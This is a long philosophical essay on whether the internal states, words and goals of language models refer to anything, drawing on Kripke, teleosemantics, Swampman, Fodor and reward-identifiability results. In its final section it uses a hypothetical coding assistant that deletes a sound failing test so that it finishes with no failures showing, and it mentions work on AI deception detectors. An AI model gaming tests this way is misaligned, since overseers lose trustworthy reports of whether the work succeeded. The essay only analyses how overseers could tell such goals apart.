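Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a version of Twin Earth for text. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* text with the same statistical properties as the English text would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to what the text means. Someone who accepts the usual verdict on Twin Earth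 can agree that the weights would be the same and still say that the two models' words refer to different things, so the example doesn't show which conclusion is right.

Chalmers gives interpretability researchers three options. They can include facts about the environment when they interpret a network, although it isn't obvious in advance which facts to include, and some may be unknown. They can restrict themselves to *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system and is therefore the same for both networks. Or they can use facts about the environment where they have them and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Chalmers thinks this compromise would usually lose little explanatory power.

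That seems right for predicting what a model will do, because the twin networks behave identically. But narrow content can't solve the problem of rival assignments by itself. In the description "the clear liquid around here", the states for "clear" and "liquid" also need referents, and Putnam's permutations leave all the relations among internal states unchanged. If we exclude everything outside the network, we lose the causal connections that could have ruled out the permuted assignments.

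### Do a language model's words refer?

Saul Kripke's account of names relies on a particular history instead of a general law. Someone gives a thing its name, for example at a baptism. Other people learn the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Your use of the name refers to the thing named at the start of this chain, which is why Luke's false belief was still about Peano.

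Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model could refer in the same way, since it learned its words from text with the right history. To make this plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to use the screen fluently, most of us would accept that Izzy's word "Peano" referred to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that reference may require some intention to use words as the community does. But this intention would have to be simple enough for small children to have, and the two leave open whether models have it.

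Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a language model's words could refer to things even if the model has no intentions. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A language model also reuses words from its training text, and it combines them in ways people can understand because that text was understandable. So even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text.

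The explanation fails for new names. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical figure, it described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. An even clearer case would be a model that draws a new picture from keyboard characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

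Lederman and Mahowald find problems with using people's intentions to supply the missing reference. The intentions of people who rate a model's answers during training seem unnecessary, because models without this training produce text that seems just as meaningful. The user's intentions seem unnecessary too, because a randomly generated prompt could happen to make the same request. Readers' interpretations would give reference to too many things. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only before wet days, we could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word. The problem would disappear if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists may already have grounds for saying that it does. A causal account of a model's words could therefore depend on an interpretationist account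 of its beliefs and intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are necessary for reference and that models lack the right kind. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. What Sita says seems false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They also quote Kripke's remark that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

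The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit. Sita counts as having one because a concept of the animal, not of the equipment, led her to say "bat". They argue that a model can't have even this, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. That is true only of the list the model starts with. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of a transformer updates the numbers for a word using the words before it. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and either could lead it to produce the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably answer that these states are only about tokens, since models learn only to predict tokens. But that is an answer to the distance problem, and they would have to defend it before using it to show that models lack the right intentions.

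Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that ChatGPT doesn't join Kripke's chains, because training uses what people wrote as data about sequences of words, much as a researcher might count how often Kant and A. J. Ayer wrote "and" without caring what either meant. But Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's names refer anyway, because designers built the system to produce true answers. In the same way, a thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth although it intends nothing. On this view, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, which nobody had designed or trained, would produce nothing true. Lederman and Mahowald object to this kind of view. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot's text to be meaningful.

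### From words to features

Even if a model's words refer, its internal states may not. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) distinguishes theories of what gives words meaning from theories of what gives mental states content. He argues that models can use words meaningfully because they rely on an existing language, even though their internal states plausibly fail the usual tests for mental content.

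Some features may still get their referents from words. A person who learns about Peano from a web page acquires both a name and a concept, and the concept then explains how they use the name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature formed because the training text mentioned the bridge, and amplifying the feature makes the model produce the bridge's name. Such a feature could plausibly inherit its referent from the name, as the person's concept does.

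Inheriting reference from words wouldn't help with many of the features that researchers care about. There is no single word from which the feature that responds to misspelled variable names and division by zero could inherit the meaning "error in the code". Inheritance also doesn't settle whether the bridge feature is about the bridge or mentions of it. A librarian who read the same texts could form a concept of the bridge and also the concept "documents that mention the bridge". Both concepts would come from the same name but have different referents.

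### Permuted assignments again

Truth charity couldn't determine whether GPT-J's "Eiffel Tower" state referred to the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum once we permuted the referents of all the model's states together. A causal account can, because the Eiffel Tower led people to write the sentences from which GPT-J formed that state, and the Colosseum did not. The edited model's answer "Rome" is then a mistake about the Eiffel Tower, and we can say so without counting the model's true beliefs.

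Causes can break ties between symmetric assignments, which neither charity nor naturalness could do. For the version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games, they support interpreting the model's internal states as being about the usual board. For the version trained on computer-generated games, the states could at most be about entries in the record of the board kept by the program that generated the games.

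But Putnam points out that the word "witch" is hard for a causal theory because there are no witches to cause anyone to say it. Text-trained models learn about many things that don't exist, and these pose no special difficulty for accounts based on charity. Robert Williams's objection about perception also applies to causal theories, unless causation distinguishes between a property and its permuted counterpart.

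A causal account still excludes nearly all permuted assignments of objects, since most objects had nothing to do with the text that formed a given state. But it can't exclude assignments to other links in the same causal chain. For example, we could reinterpret every state that seems to be about a thing as being about mentions of that thing, because the mentions also caused the state, and did so more directly than the thing itself.

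## Teleosemantics and training history

The bridge and mentions of the bridge both helped to cause the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so we can't tell from causes alone which of them it is about. According to teleosemantics, what the feature is about also depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. If training gave the feature the function of tracking the bridge, the feature could be about the bridge even though it responds only to text and pictures.

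### Proper function

On the usual definition, an organ's *proper function* is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favor them. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make noise, because animals whose hearts pumped well had more descendants, and the noise didn't affect how many they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this definition allows for malfunction. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is why animals have pineal glands. If its function were only what it can do now, we couldn't call the gland faulty. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation similarly, since a state can have the function of tracking something and fail to track it.

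An effect can keep a thing in place without being its function. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. By this definition, if a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, conducting electricity is a function of his grip, because the grip persists by letting the current through. But that is not what his grip is for, so many later definitions require a process of selection.

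Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that helped their ancestors fly, but flippers are no longer for flying. Some philosophers conclude that only recent selection determines a trait's function, which matters for models trained in several stages.

### Three verdicts on a frog

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly but can be a BB pellet. Teleosemantic theories differ on what the brain state that triggers the snap represents.

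Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey. That system spread among frogs because it fed them, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore means "there is frog food". The state doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to explain why the system spread. Critics reply that success also required that the fly carry no disease and that no crow be nearby, so the theory may make the content absurdly specific.

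Karen Neander looks instead at what selection favored the visual system for responding to. A frog's eyes detect small, dark, moving things, so on her account that is what the state represents. Selection can't have favored the eyes for detecting nutrients, which they can't detect. The eyes also respond to the light that reaches them, but Neander excludes light because responding to it was only a means of responding to the object that reflected it.

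Nicholas Shea's account starts from outcomes that evolution, learning or another kind of feedback has stabilized. A state represents the thing whose relation to that state explains how the system achieves those outcomes. For a wild frog, the outcome is getting food and the relevant relation is with food, so Shea's account seems to agree with Millikan's. But suppose a captive frog learns to snap at a dot on a screen because each snap releases a worm from a tube. Feedback has stabilized a new way of getting food, and the state could come to mean "snapping here brings food".

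| What the frog snaps at | "Frog food" (Millikan) | "Small, dark and moving" (Neander) | What explains the stabilized outcome (Shea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A BB pellet | Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| The dot on the screen, after learning | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |

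Millikan's column is based on the assumption that the state has only the function the frog inherited. But she also holds that evolved learning mechanisms can pass functions on to what they produce, so she could agree with Shea about the captive frog.

Paul Pietroski invented a case as an objection to Millikan's kind of verdict. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them see red. They enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it saves kimu from snorf. On Millikan's account, the new state therefore means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag. On Neander's account, the state means "red".

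A language model could be in the same position as the kimu. Suppose raters reward a model's true answers, and the true answers in the sample usually sound confident. Training strengthens a feature that responds to the confident tone. On Millikan's account the feature could mean "this is true", and on Neander's it means "this sounds confident". An overseer who wanted to use the feature to detect falsehoods would need to know both what it responds to and why training strengthened it, whichever of these we call its content.

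### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring. *Gradient descent*, the usual method for training networks, works on a single network and adjusts all of its weights at once. It changes each weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. No networks compete or reproduce, so one could deny that this is selection.

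A small example shows why it is at least similar. Let an internal state h be +1 or −1, let the correct output y also be +1 or −1, and let the network's output be v × h, where v is the weight of a connection. With the loss (y − vh)², each step changes v by

2ηh(y − vh)

If v starts at 0, the first change is 2ηhy. When h and y are unrelated, hy is +1 as often as −1, so the changes cancel out and the connection stays near 0. When they agree 90% of the time, hy averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and v grows until it is about 0.8. The finished network has this connection because h carried information about y.

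According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many teleosemanticists already let learning confer functions. Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of their effects, even if none of them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise conclude that the training of language models satisfies the selection requirement. I think they are right, because otherwise a state's function would depend on whether engineers trained a single network or bred a population of them.

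Even so, not everything in a trained network has a function. Some of its structure is left over from the random starting weights, and some is a side effect, like the sound a heart makes. A neuron with no outgoing connections can't affect the loss, so the gradient for its incoming weights is zero. Such a neuron may still correlate with something, but training didn't give it the function of tracking that thing.

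### The next token or the world

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model only for predicting the next token in existing text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model trained this way could have internal states about anything outside language. They adapt the question from Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols.

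The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to be about the world. The state must have a suitable causal or informational connection with the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text written by people who live in the world easily provides the connection. The function is harder to establish, because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's *proximate* function and ask whether training also gives its states *ultimate* functions that involve the world.

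There is a good argument that pretraining doesn't give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 weather reports in an archive are correct. A state that tracked the actual weather would help a model predict those 980, but on the other 20, the loss would be lower if the model predicted the reporter's mistake. The model's success therefore depends on predicting the token, even when the report is wrong. A frog's success, by contrast, depended on catching the fly, not just detecting light from it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that features in pretrained models represent only how often words occur together.

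But a thing can have the function of doing one job by doing another. In Neander's example, a gene in antelopes alters the shape of their hemoglobin, which increases their oxygen uptake and so lets them climb to richer pasture. Selection favored the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, a state could have the function of tracking the weather in order to predict the reports.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also explain why training would favor such a state over memorized sentences. There are far more ways to describe the world than facts to describe. Suppose a model has to complete 200 kinds of sentence about the locations of 50 cities. It could memorize 10,000 completions, or it could store 50 locations and 200 ways of using them. The second method needs far less storage and also works for sentences the model hasn't seen. They argue that this puts pressure on the model to track the hidden causes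 of the text.

This is a strong argument against the view that pretrained models track only which words go together. It is a weaker argument that their states are about the world, because storing 50 *reported* locations takes no more space than storing 50 actual ones. If every atlas put a city in the wrong place, the most efficient state would put it there too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining can produce world-involving functions mainly in limited domains with strict rules. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal board states persisted in training because they helped it predict legal moves. But a perfect transcript always matches the game, so the board and the record of the board contributed equally to the network's success. Its training history therefore gives us no obvious reason to say that those states represent one rather than the other.

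### What human feedback adds

Developers usually train a pretrained model further, so that it answers questions helpfully and accurately. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the effect on content with a simpler method, direct preference optimization. Judges see two answers to the same question and choose the more truthful one. Training then minimizes

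loss = −log σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

where A is the answer the judge preferred and B is the other one. For each answer, r is the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give A and less likely to give B.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this training favors internal states because they help the model say true things, and whether something is true depends on the world. A state can have the function of tracking a fact even if it sometimes fails, as a frog's detector does. They limit the claim to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

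However, truth affects the loss only through the judge's choice, whereas a frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes. If a judge wrongly believes that we use only 10% of our brains, training will favor the states that lead the model to agree. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that this stage redirects a model's representations toward human *beliefs*. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a language model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate it.

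Having a human in the chain doesn't settle the matter. Children learn the word "dog" partly because adults approve when they use it correctly, but we don't conclude that the word is about adult approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a Brains Blog post about the final version of their paper, add that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, though they acknowledge that language models depend on testimony completely. Why the judges approved matters more. If they looked up the answers, the facts explain their choices, including most of the choices that shaped the model, but if they picked whatever sounded plausible, plausibility explains their choices.

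In some kinds of training, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a program can check whether the code a model writes runs correctly, which gives a feature for errors in code a better claim to be about errors than pretraining could. The Brains Blog post discusses models that learn to control robots from images, language and records of movements. At least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings in a particular way. If such a model misjudges where a cup is, the robot fails to pick it up, which makes this case the closest parallel to the frog. By contrast, a model that only receives images may represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels, because what a model represents depends on what training rewarded, not on which senses the model has.

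The later stages of training also raise the question of which part of a feature's history determines its function. If recent selection does, a feature that formed because it predicted text could now have the function of making answers accurate, much as a penguin's wing became a flipper. But this can happen only if the later training acted on that feature. A feature for medieval poetry that made no difference to any answer the judges saw would presumably keep its function from pretraining.

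### Swampman and three networks

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This "Swampman" goes home and talks philosophy, and no one notices any difference. But he has no evolutionary history and hasn't learned anything, so on teleosemantic theories none of his states has a function, and he has no beliefs. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

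Someone could in principle create a neural network version of Swampman, an untrained duplicate of a trained network, by choosing every weight at random. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of an exact match is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks, and both would write the same sentences, but according to teleosemantics only the trained network would have states about anything.

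Copying a trained network is a more ordinary case and causes less trouble for teleosemantics. The copy has its weights because training favored them in the original, just as a frog has its eyes because of what its ancestors' eyes did. The copy's states therefore inherit the functions and contents of the original's states.

An *edited model* has been shaped by both its original training and a later edit. When researchers altered GPT-J to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the states that track the tower and the city kept the functions they had from earlier training, so the new answer is a mistake about the Eiffel Tower. But the researchers made the edit by searching for an output of one layer that would make the model answer "Rome", and then calculating a change to that layer's weights that would produce this output. If such a search counts as selection, the layer is now doing what the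 most recent selection favored. We can describe the result as an error by the whole model or as a success for the edited layer, so defenders of a theory that counts only recent selection will have to specify how small a part of a network can have its own recent history.

Millikan and Neander defend teleosemantics against Swampman by comparing their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. Just as the XYZ on Twin Earth only seems to be water, a being with the wrong history could seem to have beliefs without having any. Fred Dretske tries to weaken the intuition that Swampman has beliefs. He imagines a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of the "gas gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is.

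Shea's reply is less severe. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but thinks he will acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A network with fixed weights can't learn this way once it is in use. But its owners might test it and keep it because it answers well, which would give it at least the beginning of a history of selection.

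Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defines the meaning of something more broadly, as what it has been optimized to reflect. This makes meaning asymmetric, unlike information. A map carries as much information about a city as the city carries about the map, but only the map has been optimized to match the city. The definition also covers language models without a special clause for learning, because gradient descent optimized the models, people designed the gradient descent, and evolution produced the people.

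Demski then distinguishes two senses of "optimized". Something is *historically* optimized if an actual optimization process produced it. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves some purpose, however it came about. Swampman and the random network are optimized only in the structural sense. So are gas atoms somewhere in the universe that by chance spell out "1+1=2" for a moment. Demski leaves the choice between the two senses open. Anyone who wants Swampman to have thoughts can choose structural optimization, but then it is hard to deny that the gas means something.

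James Diacoumis, whose objection prompted Demski's essay, argues that structural optimization is no longer teleosemantics. He would rather require one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. But he concedes that without a history, several different users of a state might explain it equally well.

That concession matters for reference because, if we ask only which purpose best predicts how a network is built and behaves, we are again looking for the assignment that fits best, and permuted assignments fit equally well. Teleosemantics can improve on charity here only by using facts about what actually happened, and those same facts lead to the unwelcome verdict on Swampman.

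### Whether the theory assumes what it explains

Wu (2026) makes a different objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Teleosemantics assigns content to a state when selection has favored a mechanism for producing states that guide behavior. Wu accepts the idea of selection, which doesn't involve representation, but objects that the states must already belong to an organized system that uses them as guides. To explain how a system first came to be organized that way, a teleosemanticist can only point to an earlier system that already was.

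Wu intends this as an objection to using teleosemantics to explain how representation begins, but accepts that the theory may still explain why an existing representation has one content rather than another. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that training history can fix what a feature is about.

Neural networks may also help to answer it. An untrained network has layers that pass numbers to one another, and we can describe how a later layer uses an earlier one entirely in terms of weights. Researchers can save the network at every step and watch its random connections change into ones that track the positions of discs on a board. Wu would probably reply that this produces only a "statistical encoding", a compressed summary of patterns in the data, and that a genuine representation has to be used in a way that is sensitive to what it is about. That demand is fair, but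 a teleosemanticist can say that a later layer's use of a state becomes sensitive to content when training keeps the connection because of what the state tracks, and we can explain this without mentioning representation.

### Properties that coincided in training

Jerry Fodor raised the most serious objection for our purposes. If flies were the only small, dark moving things in a frog's pond, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark moving things. Fodor concluded that we can describe the frog's detector as being for either, and that we can't tell from its history which it is for.

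The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that every dog in a set of training photographs is on a leash and that there are no leashes without dogs. One internal state, a, is 1 when there is a dog's shape in the picture, another, b, is 1 when there is a leash, and both are otherwise 0. The network's output is v₁a + v₂b, and the correct output y is 1 for pictures labeled "dog" and 0 for the rest. Using the same kind of loss as before, each training step changes the two connections by

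change in v₁ = 2ηa(y − v₁a − v₂b)

change in v₂ = 2ηb(y − v₁a − v₂b)

Since a and b are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at 0, they both end at 0.5. If v₁ starts at 0.3 and v₂ at 0, they end at 0.65 and 0.35. That difference comes entirely from the starting weights, because training never favored the dog over the leash.

The standard reply to Fodor is that "selected for" is a causal notion. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, people labeled these pictures "dog" because they saw dogs, and would have done so without the leashes, so dogs are what the labels rewarded. But the second connection grew in response to leashes, so on Neander's account state b is about leashes. On Millikan's, b could be about dogs, since the network gave the right answer only when there was a dog. The causal reply therefore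 separates two properties that always coincided, but the result depends on which causal question we ask.

Fodor also mentions pairs of properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that if the two properties have different causal powers, they can play different parts in a history of selection, and if they don't, they are plausibly one property described in two ways. In the second case, a theory of reference doesn't need to distinguish them.

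We can also rerun a network's training with different data, whereas we can't rerun the evolution of frogs in a pond full of BB pellets. If we retrain the network from the same starting weights on photographs that include dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs, and people label them as before, v₁ will end at 1 and v₂ at 0. This confirms the causal claim that dogs, rather than leashes, earned the reward.

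An altered run is informative about the original only if it preserves whatever produced the original labels. If we had asked people to label the leashes instead, v₂ would have ended at 1 and v₁ at 0, but that would show only that gradient descent learns whatever we reward. Sometimes we don't know what produced the original labels. A judge who preferred answers that were both true and confident may never have considered which mattered more, and may have no settled disposition about cases where truth and confidence conflict. Even a clear result concerns a different network from the original. If actual history determines function, the new run is evidence about why the original connections grew, but it can't give them a function they didn't already have.

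Other rival interpretations would remain however we reran the training. Suppose we rotate every move by a half-turn in the randomly generated games that trained one version of Othello-GPT. The rotated games are also legal and were equally likely to come up, so the training data would have exactly the same statistics as before. Training on them would favor the same kinds of states for the same reasons, and we still couldn't say that the state we label "my disc on C5" has the function of tracking C5 and not F4.

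## What an AI's goals are directed at

Several of the constraints on interpretation rely on beliefs being accurate or inaccurate, which goals can't be. An agent that aims to reach a coin and never gets there has failed, but it wasn't necessarily wrong about anything. A goal is about the condition that would satisfy it, and we usually have to work out that condition from what the agent does.

Chalmers states the usual principle for attributing desires. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The principle connects desires to actions only through beliefs, so the same actions can fit different desires if we also attribute different beliefs. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may want the program to work and believe that the test was faulty. Or it may know that the test was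 sound and want only to finish with no failures on the screen. An overseer would respond to these two cases very differently.

We usually know an animal's goals in advance, so we can infer its beliefs from its behavior. If a dog heads for the bedroom, we infer that it thinks there is food there, because we know that it likes food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of AI systems, which makes any attribution "very underdetermined". It adds that several similar sets of beliefs might predict the same behavior, and that there may be no fact about which set a system really has.

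### What choices reveal

Decision theory seems to offer a solution. A *representation theorem* shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can assign it probabilities and utilities on which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Someone who knew all of Karl's preferences could then calculate what he believes and wants. Davidson and Lewis both had in mind a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory.

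Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, object that this theorem fixes only the product of each probability and utility. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of a claim measures how welcome the news would be that it is true, and a claim that is bound to be true has a utility of 0. Here are two readings of Karl's attitudes to tomorrow's weather:

| Weather | Probability (reading A) | Utility (reading A) | Probability (reading B) | Utility (reading B) | Product on both |
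|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 30% | 2 | 45% | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| Cloud | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 30% | −2 | 15% | −4 | −0.6 |

On reading A, Karl thinks cloud is more likely than sun, and he dislikes rain as much as he likes sun. On reading B, he thinks sun is more likely than cloud, and he dislikes rain three times as much as he likes sun. We get B from A by choosing a number c, here 0.25, and applying two rules to every claim X:

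new P(X) = P(X) × (1 + cU(X))

new U(X) = U(X) / (1 + cU(X))

As long as 1 + cU(X) stays positive, a claim with a higher utility on A also has a higher utility on B. Karl therefore has the same preferences on both readings, even between combinations such as "sun or cloud" and "cloud or rain". The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be in Karl's view, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited in this way.

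Other theorems yield a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming more about the agent. Leonard Savage's requires preferences among acts that nobody could perform, such as one with the same outcome whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. The philosopher James Joyce adds facts about which of two claims the agent finds more likely, which an interpreter can't infer from the agent's choices. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. You might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice of meal would reveal this. Naturalness can't settle which set of probabilities in the table is correct, because neither is more natural than the other.

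Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that charity can't fill the gap, because an interpreter can't apply it without already knowing what evidence Karl has and what he believed beforehand. Their objection is very strong against anyone who hopes to derive beliefs and desires from choices alone, but weaker against Lewis, whose interpreter also knows what is happening inside Karl. In a network, a probe might find an internal estimate of a 30% chance of rain, which would favor reading A. But we would need some reason other than the network's choices to treat that state as a probability estimate.

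### Opposite goals with the same behavior

Representation theorems assume that agents choose well by their own lights. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They write about inferring what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent. A *policy* π specifies what the agent does in each situation. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy:

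π = p(R)

The planner, p, includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both p and the reward function, R, from it.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button and always presses the right one. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Right |
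| Choose the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Right |
| Press right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Right |

This works for more realistic planners too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

For every explanation of an agent's behavior, there is another that fits equally well, in which the agent wants exactly the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. A program that wins at chess, for example, could be trying to lose and consistently choosing the wrong moves for that goal. Watching more games can't settle which explanation is right, because both fit every move.

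The backward explanation is almost as simple as the original, so complexity is little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and a program for p and R needs only a short extra instruction to reverse both signs.

Simplicity even favors some absurd explanations. Any planner and reward function together determine the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But given the policy, a very short program can add "and the agent wants nothing" or "and the agent values each of these actions for its own sake". A realistic account of a person would have to be longer, because it would have to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic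 account is longer but don't prove it, and they note that all such comparisons depend on the programming language.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* returns to this problem and compares it with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. Preferences are different because we may want to act on them. Someone who got Karl's preferences backward could predict his behavior perfectly and still give him everything he hated when trying to help. The correct and reversed accounts also differ on what would happen if an agent became better at getting what it wants, which matters in practice because developers keep making their systems more capable.

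Lewis's rationalization principle rules out the backward planner, since it makes the agent choose badly every time. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the principle a *normative assumption*, meaning a premise about what counts as reasonable that no observation of behavior can establish. The principle still permits an agent that values pressing the right button for its own sake. We would reject that explanation for a person because people rarely want such things, but we know much less about what goals a trained network might have. Looking inside the network might show how it compares its options, but wouldn't by itself show whether a larger number stands for a better option or a worse one, just as measuring a logic gate doesn't show which value stands for "true".

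### Rewards that behavior can and cannot separate

If we know the planner, behavior tells us more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Some of it is harmless. One change that never affects which policies are best is *potential shaping*:

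R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the agent from situation s to situation s′, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. Φ can assign any number to a situation, but must assign 0 to situations where the task is over. For example, a corridor might have a start, a middle and an end, with γ equal to 0.9 and Φ equal to 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
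|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 9 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0 |
| Wait in the middle | 0 | −1 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −10 |

R₁ and R₂ rank all routes from the start alike, because each route has the same total on both. Walking straight to the end earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on R₁ and 9 + 0 = 9 on R₂, and pausing once in the middle earns 8.1 on both. The difference between the two functions really is like a change of temperature scale, even though R₁ seems to describe an agent that wants to reach the end and R₂ one that wants to reach the middle. So we shouldn't identify a goal with the moment at which an agent collects its reward.

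Many more reward functions are consistent with the behavior of an agent that always takes the best action than with the behavior of one that sometimes makes mistakes. If the second agent errs more often when less is at stake, how often it errs shows how much it values each option.

Other ambiguities matter as soon as the environment changes. Suppose an agent can either take a snack it values at 0.3 or press a button that opens a door half the time and rings a bell the other half. An agent that values the open door at 1 and the bell at 0 expects 0.5 from the button, so it presses it. An agent that values the bell at 1 and the open door at 0 also presses it, for the same expected value. If someone then repairs the button so that it always opens the door, the first agent keeps pressing it and the second takes the snack. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the effects of an action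 change, an observer who has learned a reward function from the old behavior may know almost nothing about how the agent now values that action.

Beliefs can cause the same problem even when we know the goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments to keep patients healthy. The system knows that treatment 1 works for 60% of the patients it has seen and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the system has observed. On one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. On the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. If the system chose treatment 0, an observer who accepted the first model might conclude that it had stopped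 caring about health, when it had only formed a different belief about blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues show that observing a system in several environments narrows the range of models it could have.

### A coin at the end of every level

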